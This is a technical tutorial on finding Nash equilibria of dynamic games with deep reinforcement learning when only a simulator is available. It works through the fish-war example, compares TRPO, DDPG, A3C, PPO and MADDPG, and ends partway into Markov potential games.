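# Using deep reinforcement learning to find Nash equilibria in dynamic games with unknown dynamics and rewards

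## Dynamic games, Nash equilibrium and learning from a simulator

In a dynamic game, several players act repeatedly on a shared system, and each player's actions change the conditions that all of them face later. Examples include countries fishing the same stock, phones transmitting on the same radio channel, and firms competing repeatedly in the same auctions. Game theorists usually describe the outcome of such a game by a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only its own policy.

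When the equations of a game are known, it is sometimes possible to solve them for the equilibrium. Often they are not known, and there is only a simulator, a program that takes everyone's actions and returns the new state and everyone's rewards, and whose inner workings are unavailable or too complicated to solve. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial, error and reward, needs only the simulator. A natural approach is to train the players on it until their policies settle, and hope that these policies form a Nash equilibrium. Whether they do depends on the game and on how the players are trained, and checking takes some work.

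### The parts of the game

A dynamic game has $N$ players and a state $x$, which holds everything about the shared situation that matters for the future. At each time step $t$ the players observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Write $a_k$ for player $k$'s action and $a$ for the actions of all the players together. Each player $k$ then collects a reward $r_k(x, a)$, and the state moves to a new value $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x, a)$, the transition rule. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 scales down rewards that arrive later, and each player tries to make its expected return as large as it can:

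$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_k(x_t, a_t)\right]$$

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the game continues for another step. Discounting also keeps the problem well posed. In some undiscounted games, it is always better to delay a risky move by one more step, so no optimal strategy exists.

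Game theorists call this object a stochastic game, and computer scientists often call it a Markov game. With one player, it becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model in single-agent reinforcement learning. In some games, such as card games, a player sees only part of the state, so its policy has to rely on what it has observed so far.

A small example will serve throughout. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled international conflicts over fishing rights as a game in which two countries fish one stock. The rules extend directly to any number $N$ of countries. The state $x$ is the size of the stock. Country $k$ catches a share $w_k$ of it and earns $\log(w_k x)$, so that each extra tonne is worth less than the one before. Whatever the countries leave in the sea then grows:

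$$x_{t+1} = \left(x_t - \sum_k w_k x_t\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

In these units, an unfished stock settles at 1. The countries do not compete on price and are connected only through the stock. All figures below use two countries, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so $\alpha\gamma = 0.45$.

If the two countries fished so as to maximise their joint return, each would take a share $(1-\alpha\gamma)/2 = 0.275$. In the Nash equilibrium each takes

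$$w = \frac{1-\alpha\gamma}{\alpha\gamma + N(1-\alpha\gamma)} = \frac{0.55}{1.55} = 0.355$$

The stock settles at 0.45 in the first case and at 0.29 in the second, where both countries are worse off. The fish war is a tragedy of the commons with a closed-form solution, so it makes a good test. One can train a learner on a simulator of the game and compare its shares with the equilibrium share of 0.355.

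### Plans fixed in advance and policies that respond

A player in a dynamic game can choose either an open-loop plan or a feedback policy. An open-loop plan is a list of actions for every future step, drawn up at the start, such as "land 0.12 units every year" in the fish war. A feedback policy, also called a closed-loop policy, is a rule that maps the current state to an action, such as "land 27.5% of the current stock".

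A single decision-maker in a world without chance can foresee every state, so the best fixed plan does as well as the best feedback policy. When chance affects the state, a feedback policy can adapt. For example, after a bad spawning year, a fleet with a feedback policy cuts back, while a fleet committed to a fixed tonnage goes on landing it. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo, 2018) studies feedback policies because a sequence of actions computed beforehand cannot adapt to random transitions and is therefore unlikely to be optimal.

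In a game, the distinction between open-loop plans and feedback policies matters even without chance, and the fish war is an extreme example. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, showed that when both countries commit to open-loop plans, the equilibrium coincides with the cooperative outcome, 0.275 each. Suppose country 1 overfishes. If country 2 is following an open-loop plan, it still lands the same number of tonnes in future, so country 1 alone bears the loss from the smaller stock. If country 2 is following a feedback policy, its landings shrink with the stock, so it bears part of the loss. Each country then has more incentive to overfish, and in equilibrium both do. The open-loop result matches cooperation only when the stock is the only link between the countries, and Amir and Nannerup warn that open-loop plans lose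 many of their equilibrium properties once growth is uncertain.

The equilibrium of a dynamic game depends on what information the players can use to choose their actions. A neural network that takes the current state as input is a feedback policy, so the relevant benchmark for it in the fish war is 0.355.

### Best responses and deviation gains

Let $\pi_k$ be player $k$'s policy and $\pi_{-k}$ the policies of all the other players. A best response is a policy that maximizes player $k$'s return while $\pi_{-k}$ stays fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that if the other players' policies are fixed and depend only on the state, averaging the transition rule and the reward over their actions gives an ordinary single-player Markov decision process whose optimal policy is the best response. The result fails when the other players are also learning,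 because the transition rule that player $k$ faces then keeps changing.

In the fish war the best response comes out by hand. Let the other countries together take a share $W$ of the stock, leaving $(1-W)x$. The most that country $k$ can earn from stock $x$ onwards has the form $A \log x + B$, with $A = 1/(1-\alpha\gamma)$. The country therefore picks its catch $c$ to maximise

$$\log c + \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha\gamma} \log\big((1-W)x - c\big)$$

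and the solution is $c = (1-\alpha\gamma)(1-W)x$. With the numbers above, the best response is to take 55% of whatever the other country leaves. In equilibrium both countries do this at once, so $w = 0.55(1-w)$, which gives 0.355; the same step with $N$ countries gives the general formula.

The deviation gain of player $k$ is the most it could add to its return by changing its policy alone:

$$d_k(\pi) = \max_{\pi_k'} J_k(\pi_k', \pi_{-k}) - J_k(\pi_k, \pi_{-k})$$

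The deviation gain $d_k$ is never negative, since a player can always keep its current policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies for which every $d_k$ is zero. An approximate equilibrium, or $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, is a set of policies for which no $d_k$ exceeds a stated number $\varepsilon$. Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, define both as bounds on the largest deviation gain of any player.

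What would a lone deviator gain if the two countries were cooperating? Amir and Nannerup give the return of a country that takes a constant share $w_1$ while the other takes $w_2$. Rearranged, and starting from a stock of 1, it is

$$J_1 = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\log w_1 + \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha\gamma}\log(1 - w_1 - w_2)\right]$$

When each country catches 0.275 of the stock, country 1's return is −19.44. The returns are negative because every catch is smaller than one unit, and only the differences between them matter. Country 1's best response is to catch 55% of the 0.725 that country 2 leaves, or 0.399, which raises its return to −18.36. The deviation gain is therefore 1.08. A different starting stock would add the same constant to these two returns and leave the gain unchanged.

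| Shares of countries 1 and 2 | Stock settles at | Return of country 1 | Return of country 2 | Largest deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: 0.275, 0.275 | 0.45 | −19.44 | −19.44 | 1.08 |
| Country 1 deviates: 0.399, 0.275 | 0.33 | −18.36 | −22.07 | 0.31 |
| Equilibrium: 0.355, 0.355 | 0.29 | −20.48 | −20.48 | 0 |

Because rewards are logarithmic, a gain of 1.08 is worth as much to country 1 as an 11% larger catch every year forever. Country 2, which keeps its strategy, loses 2.63. The deviation gain does not measure how good an outcome is for the countries. In the table, the cooperative pair is better for both countries than the equilibrium, but it is the worst approximate equilibrium of the three because it is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium only for $\varepsilon \geq 1.08$.

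Returns are flat near a best response, so the deviation gain can be tiny even when the shares differ noticeably from their equilibrium values. Against a rival at the equilibrium share, for example, a country that takes 0.34 instead of 0.355 gives up only 0.02 of return. An $\varepsilon$ therefore means little unless it is compared with the other differences in return that the game can produce.

The 1.08 also depends on country 2 continuing to take 27.5% whatever happens. A country that remembers the past could instead threaten to switch permanently to the equilibrium share after the first cheat. Amir and Nannerup review this case, which Cave analysed in 1987. At the values used here, the threat is enough to deter cheating, because a country that takes 0.399 once and then faces equilibrium fishing for ever ends up 0.82 worse off than if it had kept cooperating. Cooperation is therefore an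 equilibrium when policies can depend on the past, but not when they can depend only on the current stock. An equilibrium in feedback policies, however, remains an equilibrium when the players can also use memory.

A learner that uses a neural network is also restricted to the policies the network can represent. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues therefore define an equilibrium relative to a family of policies, in which no player gains by moving to another policy in the family, though a player might still gain by moving outside it. They expect the difference between this equilibrium and an unrestricted one to shrink as the family grows richer. In the fish war there is no difference even for the simplest family, constant shares, because the best response to a constant share is itself a constant share.

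For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's reward is the other's loss, there is a single summary number. One return $J$ describes both players, with player 1 maximising it and player 2 minimising it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

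Player 1's deviation gain is the first term minus $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and player 2's is $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ minus the second term. Adding the gains cancels this common return, so exploitability is their average, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, two players who always choose rock draw every time, but either could win every time by switching to paper, so exploitability is 1, the maximum. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, exploitability is 0. The example also shows why policies often have to be random, because an opponent who knows a deterministic policy in this game can beat it every time.

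The fish war is not zero-sum, so one reports the players' deviation gains or their sum, called NashConv. An equilibrium is also a less appealing target outside the zero-sum case, because a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a policy from one of them is not guaranteed to do well against players following another.

### What it means not to know the equations

The derivation of the 55% rule used the logarithm in the reward and the exponent in the growth law. The general equation-based method, as Valcarcel Macua and colleagues describe it, requires such knowledge at every step. One first solves the transition rule backwards, so that each action becomes a function of the current state and the next one. In the fish war, a country's catch is the stock, minus what must have stayed in the sea to produce next year's stock, minus the other countries' catches. One then substitutes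 these expressions for the actions into the rewards, differentiates to get a condition that any equilibrium must meet, guesses a form for the policies, and checks whether the guess satisfies the condition. In the fish war, guessing that each country catches a constant share of the stock works. The method can fail in other games. The transition rule may have no inverse, limits on the actions need special arguments, a wrong guess leaves equations with no solution, and if the rewards are not concave, a policy that passes the check may not be an equilibrium.

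None of these steps is available when the dynamics and rewards are unknown, but the learner can submit actions to a simulator and record what it returns. For example, if the stock is 0.45 and each country catches 0.124, the simulator returns a reward of −2.09 to each and a new stock of 0.45. The learner cannot tell from these numbers that the growth law is a square root, that the reward is a logarithm, or even that country 1's reward does not depend on country 2's catch. A black-box learner adjusts its policy over many thousands of such records to increase the rewards, without trying to recover these facts.

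Papers define the setting in slightly different ways. *Approximating Nash Equilibria for Black-Box Games* (2018) calls a game black-box when its payoffs have no closed-form expression or their gradients cannot be obtained symbolically or numerically. *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games* (2019) uses the term simulation-based game and stresses that each query gives only a noisy estimate of the payoffs and that queries are usually resource-intensive, so an algorithm should make few of them.

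Who lacks the knowledge also matters. In Chen and Li's setting, each player observes the state and its own reward but never the other players' actions or rewards. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) discusses a setting with even less information, in which a player may not even know that it has an opponent. Someone who owns a simulator and wants an equilibrium from it is in a much better position, because they control all the players, can reset the state at will, and can freeze one player's policy and replay the game with a different policy for another. Freezing policies lets them estimate a player's deviation gain without any equations, by training that player afresh against the others' fixed policies and measuring how much its return rises.

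### From Markov games to black-box learners

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and the classical algorithms for solving them assume that the transition rule is known. Littman's 1994 paper brought stochastic games to machine learning and dropped that assumption for two-player zero-sum games. It built on Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state from experience and favours the action with the highest estimate. Littman's variant, minimax-Q, stores a value for each pair of player and opponent actions. It then solves a small matrix game in each state to find the randomised choice of action with the best worst-case value.

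The test was a simple version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Two ordinary Q-learners trained against each other for a million steps, and one of the resulting policies won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-built one. Littman then froze each learned policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policy won none of its games against its challenger, while the two minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of theirs. The Q-learning policy therefore had a very large deviation gain, despite its good results against ordinary opponents.

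Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the idea to players whose interests are only partly opposed. Their algorithm treats the current value estimates in each state as a one-shot game, computes a Nash equilibrium of that game, and uses the equilibrium's value in the next update. The convergence proof places strong restrictions on the one-shot games that arise during learning. According to Garrido-Merchán, nobody can verify these restrictions in advance, and in effect they limit the result to cooperative and zero-sum games. Hu and Wellman's experiments violated the restrictions, but learning still converged every time in a grid game with one set of equilibrium values. It sometimes failed to converge in another that had three.

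Littman later wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that it is "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved". Research on the idea continues, however. *DNQ* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate the payoffs in each state, passes them to an external equilibrium solver, and then pulls the players' policies towards the solver's answer.

Methods of this family have to solve a game in every update, and in their original form they store a table of values for all joint actions. As Chen and Li observe, tables cannot handle continuous actions, such as the size of a fish catch. Policy gradient methods avoid both problems by adjusting a policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises its return.

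In 2018, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues proposed learning an equilibrium, when the dynamics and rewards are unknown, with any deep reinforcement learning method that handles continuous states and actions. They named TRPO (trust region policy optimization), DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), all developed for single-player problems. They demonstrated TRPO on a game in which four radio transmitters with limited batteries interfere with one another. Their guarantee covers only Markov potential games, in which a single objective reflects every player's incentive to deviate. The fish war with constant shares is one such game.

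## Choosing the learner: TRPO, DDPG, A3C and PPO

TRPO, DDPG, A3C and PPO (proximal policy optimization, now the usual default) are single-player algorithms that treat everything outside the player as one fixed environment. To see how they work, suppose for now that this assumption holds in the fish war, so that only country 1 learns and country 2 takes 0.355 of the stock every year. Country 1 then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and we can drop the player subscripts. The state $x$ is the stock and the action $a$ is country 1's share.

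### The policy gradient and the advantage

Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ be the probability with which a neural network with parameters $\theta$ picks action $a$ in state $x$. The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It plays the game with the current policy, adds up the discounted rewards $R_t$ that followed each action, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\, R_t$$

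Averaged over many plays, this is the gradient of the expected return. The simulator's equations do not appear in it because the probability of a whole play is a product of the policy's probabilities and the transition rule's probabilities. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and the transition terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero.

Raw returns are a poor learning signal. Suppose country 1 currently takes about 0.30 of the stock, with a little random variation. Starting from a stock of 1, taking 0.355 this year and then going back to 0.30 gives a return of −20.72, while taking 0.25 this year gives −20.82. REINFORCE would push down the probability of both shares by nearly the same amount, and would need a very large number of samples to learn that 0.355 is better.

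The remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average direction unchanged and can reduce the noise a great deal. The usual baseline is the value function $V(x)$, the expected return from $x$ under the current policy, which a second network estimates. What remains is an estimate of the advantage

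$$A(x,a) = Q(x,a) - V(x)$$

where $Q(x,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $x$ and following the policy afterwards. In the example, the advantage of 0.355 is +0.03 and that of 0.25 is −0.07, so the update now makes the better share more likely and the worse one less likely. Researchers call the policy network the actor and the value network the critic.

### TRPO

A gradient gives a direction but not a safe step size. A step that is too large can ruin the policy, and the next batch of data then comes from that policy. TRPO therefore limits how far the policy can move in one update.

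Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\tilde\pi$,

$$J(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A_\pi(x_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation runs over the states that the new policy visits, and there is no data on those before anyone has tried it. TRPO therefore uses the states that the old policy visited and corrects only for the changed action probabilities:

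$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)} A_{\text{old}}(x,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le \delta$$

If the new policy takes an action 1.5 times as often as the old one, the action's recorded advantage is multiplied by 1.5. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

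The limit comes from a theorem. Let $L(\tilde\pi)$ be the estimate of $J(\tilde\pi)$ that uses the old policy's states. Then

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge L(\tilde\pi) - C \max_x \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{x,a}|A_\pi(x,a)|$$

The right-hand side equals $J(\pi)$ when the policy does not change, so an update that maximises the right-hand side never lowers the return. But at $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ is 360 times the largest advantage, which permits only tiny steps. The practical TRPO algorithm only approximates the version with the guarantee, because it replaces the penalty with the fixed limit $\delta$, averages the divergence over states instead of taking the maximum, and ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

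In each update, the learner first runs the current policy and estimates the advantage of each recorded action. It then uses the conjugate gradient method to find a direction that accounts for the curvature of the KL limit. Finally, it searches along that direction for a step that stays within the limit. Schulman and colleagues used a limit of $\delta = 0.01$ in all their simulated robot experiments, where TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. An otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty instead of the limit never learned to hop or walk forwards.

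Suppose country 1 draws its share from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02. If an update changes only the mean, the KL divergence is the squared shift divided by $2 \times 0.02^2$, so $\delta = 0.01$ limits the shift to about 0.0028. Moving the mean from 0.30 to 0.355 therefore takes at least 20 updates.

Someone who controls the simulator can also use a variant of TRPO called vine. It returns to selected states and tries several actions from each, using the same random numbers for every action. This gives much better advantage estimates but requires many more simulator calls.

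### DDPG

DDPG instead uses a deterministic policy $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a critic $Q_\phi(x,a)$ that estimates the value of any action in any state. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) designed it for continuous actions, such as joint torques, in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. Dividing such actions into a grid quickly becomes unworkable. A robot arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 2,187 possible actions.

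At each simulator step the learner does the following.

1. It takes the action $\mu_\theta(x)$ plus random noise, so that it explores, and stores the record $(x, a, r, x')$ in a large memory, the replay buffer.
2. It draws a random batch of old records from the buffer and computes a target for each, $y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\phi'}(x', \mu_{\theta'}(x'))$.
3. It changes the critic to reduce $(Q_\phi(x,a) - y)^2$.
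4. It changes the policy in the direction $\nabla_a Q_\phi(x,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(x)}\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(x)$.
5. It moves the target networks a little towards the current ones, $\phi' \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1-\tau)\phi'$, and likewise for $\theta'$.

In step 4, the critic gives the slope of estimated value with respect to the action, and the policy shifts its action in the direction that increases that value. In the fish war, a perfect critic would give a slope of +0.96 at a share of 0.30 and zero at the best response, 0.355.

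The target networks $\phi'$ and $\theta'$ are slowly updated copies of $\phi$ and $\theta$. Without them, every change to the critic would also change the target it is trained to match. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without target networks was very poor in many environments.

The replay buffer lets DDPG use each simulator step many times. The target in step 2 takes only $r$ and $x'$ from a record, and these depend on the environment, not on the policy that chose $a$. A record from an old policy is therefore as good as a new one, as long as the environment has not changed.

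### A3C

Successive records from one play of a game are similar, which makes training unstable. DDPG therefore trains on a mix of records sampled from its buffer. A3C gets varied records without a buffer by running many workers in parallel, each with its own copy of the simulator and in a different part of the game.

A worker plays for up to $k$ steps with the current policy and estimates the advantage of each action from the rewards it then received and the critic's value for the state where it stopped:

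$$\hat A(x_t,a_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(x_{t+k}) - V(x_t)$$

A longer stretch of real rewards relies less on the critic but carries more noise. The worker then changes the shared networks, without waiting for the other workers, in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\,\hat A(x_t,a_t) + \beta\,\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t))$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Mnih and colleagues added this term because policies otherwise tended to settle too early on one action. Their method beat the best earlier results on Atari video games in half the training time, on a multi-core processor instead of a graphics card.

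### PPO

PPO keeps TRPO's ratio but replaces the limit on the KL divergence with something much simpler. Write $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid x_t)$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

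where clip holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Take an action that the old policy chose with probability 0.40. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the new probability passes 0.48, so there is no reason to go further. If its advantage is negative, the same happens below 0.32. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If the probability of a good action has fallen to 0.20, the clipped term is the larger of the two, so the minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability back up.

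In each iteration of PPO, several parallel workers play a fixed number of steps. The learner estimates the advantages, then makes several passes over this batch with ordinary gradient steps before discarding it. Ordinary policy gradient methods use each batch only once, because repeated steps on the same data tend to produce destructively large policy changes.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, training for a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the same objective without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39. Clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old policy, but an update can still do so. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective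 does not define a formal trust region, meaning a set of policies that an update cannot leave.

### Which of them people still use

PPO is the most widely used of the four. It is common in training language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to improve on it. It is also one of the main learners in the game benchmarks of Rudolph and colleagues.

DDPG is also still used for continuous control. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) adds a new replay scheme, and *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies DDPG with $\tau = 0.005$ to a simulated underwater robot that follows pipelines.

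TRPO is now used more for its theory than as an algorithm. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, bases a new method for language models on TRPO's improvement bound. TRPO is harder to implement than PPO, and it does not work with networks that contain random noise or share parameters between the policy and critic.

There is little reason to choose A3C for a new project, though the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still teaches it. Schulman and colleagues found in 2017 that A2C, a version whose workers wait for one another, did as well as A3C or better. PPO beat A2C on almost all of the robot tasks they tested.

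### When the other players learn too

Now let country 2 learn as well. The transition rule that player $k$ faces, averaged over the other players' actions, is

$$P_k(x' \mid x, a_k) = \sum_{a_{-k}} \Big(\prod_{j\neq k}\pi_j(a_j \mid x)\Big)\, P(x' \mid x, a_k, a_{-k})$$

Its reward is an average of the same kind. Because the formula includes the policies $\pi_j$, $P_k$ changes whenever another player updates, even though $P$ stays fixed. Suppose the stock is 0.45 and country 1 takes a fraction 0.275 of it. If country 2 also takes 0.275, next year's stock is 0.45. If country 2 has learned to take 0.355, next year's stock is 0.41. Country 1 now gets a different result from the same action in the same state, as if the biology of the fish had changed.

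Single-player theory excludes this. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the usual condition that an optimal policy depending only on the current state exists as long as the transition rule and the reward depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time. The learners above each run into different problems.

TRPO's guarantee compares two policies of one player in the same environment. The identity behind it would be false if the transition rule changed between the old policy and the new one. In the fish war, suppose both countries start from the cooperative share of 0.275, with a return of −19.44 each. If country 1 alone moves to 0.29, its return rises to −19.19, consistent with the guarantee. The same holds for country 2 if it moves alone. But if both move to 0.29 at once, each return falls slightly, to −19.48.

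This also means that returns during training are a poor measure of progress towards an equilibrium. Here they have to fall at some point, because each country gets only −20.48 at the equilibrium. The guarantee holds again, subject to TRPO's usual approximations, when one player updates while the others stay frozen, and some training schemes rely on this.

DDPG's buffer holds records of play against policies that opponents have since changed. If half of country 1's records date from when country 2 took a share of 0.275 and half from after it moved to 0.355, the critic averages over the two. Country 1's policy then settles at a share of about 0.374, whereas its best response is 0.399 to the old share and 0.355 to the new one. The error grows with the size of the buffer, although a large buffer is an advantage in the single-player case.

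**PPO and A3C** discard their data quickly, so what they learn from reflects opponents' policies from at most about one iteration ago. However, this leaves them a small, noisy sample, and the other players add to the noise. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) analyses a game in which $N$ players choose between two actions and earn a reward only if they coordinate. In this game, the probability that a gradient estimate from a single sample points in the right direction halves with each additional player. Larger batches help, and a fast simulator makes them practical. Even with perfect gradients, learners that all update at once can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it.

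### Policies that have to be random

A deterministic policy like DDPG's cannot represent the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. DDPG adds noise during training, but only for exploration, and the policy it learns is still deterministic. Garrido-Merchán works through a zero-sum game with two states in which both players also have to randomise in each state, one of them with probabilities of two thirds and one third.

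DDPG does not apply to rock-paper-scissors because it needs a slope with respect to the action, and the actions are discrete. But games with continuous actions can require randomising too. Suppose two players each pick a number between −1 and 1. Player 1 loses the square of the distance between the numbers, and player 2 wins it. If player 2 always picks the same number, player 1 does best to match it, and player 2 then gains by switching. In the equilibrium, player 1 picks 0 and player 2 picks −1 or 1 with equal probability. DDPG cannot represent player 2's policy because it learns only deterministic policies.

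The usual PPO policy for continuous actions is not well suited either to a strategy that mixes between opposite ends of the action range. In the experiments of Schulman et al. (2017), the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, which concentrates probability around one value. With only one or two action dimensions, an easy solution is to divide the range into a grid and have the network assign a probability to each point.

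TRPO, A3C and PPO can represent policies that assign any probabilities to a finite set of actions, including equilibrium policies that are random, but training may not find them. The fish war doesn't require random policies, because the equilibrium share of 0.355 is a deterministic policy.

### Critics that see every player's action

There is a partial repair for the moving environment. The transition rule $P_k$ moves because it averages over the other players' actions. If the critic knows those actions, there is nothing to average over: given the state and everybody's actions, the next state follows the fixed rule $P$. This is the idea of MADDPG (multi-agent DDPG), which Lowe and colleagues introduced. Each player $k$ has its own policy $\mu_k(o_k)$, which uses only what that player observes, $o_k$, and its own critic $Q_k(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which takes in all the actions. The critic's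 target is

$$y = r_k + \gamma\, Q_k'\big(x', \mu_1'(o_1'), \dots, \mu_N'(o_N')\big)$$

and the policy follows the critic's slope with respect to the player's own action only. Because each player has a separate critic, their rewards can conflict. After training, the critics are no longer necessary, and each player acts on its own observations.

Training requires more information than plain DDPG does. The learner must record the observations and actions of all players, and computing the target $y$ also requires everyone's current policies. Someone who owns the simulator and trains all the players has this information, but a firm learning against rivals in a real market cannot get it. Lowe and colleagues show how a player can instead estimate the others' policies from their past behaviour, but the player must still see what the others observed and did.

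Garrido-Merchán argues that, even with this critic, each player's target moves as the others learn, and old records come from a joint policy that nobody plays any more. Lowe and colleagues stress that records containing all the actions stay valid descriptions of the environment. Both are right about different parts of the algorithm. The critic can learn from old records what follows from a given set of actions. But when MADDPG improves player $k$'s policy, it takes the other players' actions from the buffer. In the fish war, with the half-old and half-new buffer from before, even a perfect critic would lead country 1 to a share of 0.374. Computing the other players' actions from their current policies would remove this error, but each player would still be adapting to others whose policies keep changing.

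The evidence from practice is mixed as well. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compares critics that see everything with critics that see only one player's information, in theory and across many environments, and finds that neither is strictly better. In *Solving Markov Equilibrium Games by Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong trained two competing firms with MADDPG in a model whose equilibrium is known from a formula. Some runs reached the equilibrium and others diverged.

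### Choosing by case

| Situation | First choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions | PPO | DDPG needs a slope with respect to the action |
| Continuous actions, equilibrium may require randomising | PPO, on a grid if there are few action dimensions | DDPG's policy is deterministic |
| Continuous actions, deterministic equilibrium, cheap simulator | PPO | Fresh data costs little and describes the current opponents |
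| Continuous actions, deterministic equilibrium, costly simulator | MADDPG | It reuses each simulator step many times |
| Continuous actions, one player learning against frozen opponents | DDPG if the simulator is costly, otherwise PPO | The environment is fixed, so old records stay valid |

Often one does not know in advance whether the equilibrium requires randomising. PPO is then the safer start, because its policy can stay random or become almost deterministic during training, an option that a learner restricted to deterministic policies does not have. If PPO's policies settle on a single action in every state and the simulator is slow, it makes sense to try MADDPG on the same game and compare the deviation gains of the two results.

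The choice of learner should start with a rough estimate of simulation time. If a simulator step takes a millisecond, a million steps take about 17 minutes on one processor, and there is no need to economize on data. If a step takes ten seconds, as it might for a detailed model of a power grid, a million steps take almost four months, and reusing old data may be the only way to train. In that case it helps to keep the replay buffer short so that it discards data from opponents' outdated policies, though a shorter buffer also saves less simulation time.

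## Games that reduce to one control problem

When several players learn at once, one player's improvement can undo another's. In some games this does no lasting harm, because a single function of all the policies rises by exactly what any player gains by changing only its own policy. If that function can be written down, TRPO or PPO can use it as an ordinary reward to train one learner that controls all the players, and can reach a Nash equilibrium this way.

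### The potential function

A dynamic game is a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi$ of all the players' policies such that

$$J_k(\pi_k', \pi_{-k}) - J_k(\pi_k, \pi_{-k}) = \Phi(\pi_k', \pi_{-k}) - \Phi(\pi_k, \pi_{-k})$$

for every player $k$ and all policies, wherever the game starts. The function $\Phi$ is the potential. The equation covers changes by one player only. If two players change policy at once, $\Phi$ can rise while both returns fall.

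Suppose the policies $\pi^*$ maximise $\Phi$. If player $k$ could add 1 to its return by changing its policy alone, $\Phi$ would rise by 1 too, which is impossible at a maximum. So $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium. The argument also covers imperfect training. A lone deviation can raise $\Phi$ by no more than its distance from the maximum, so

$$d_k(\pi) \le \max \Phi - \Phi(\pi)$$

and a learner that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum has found an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

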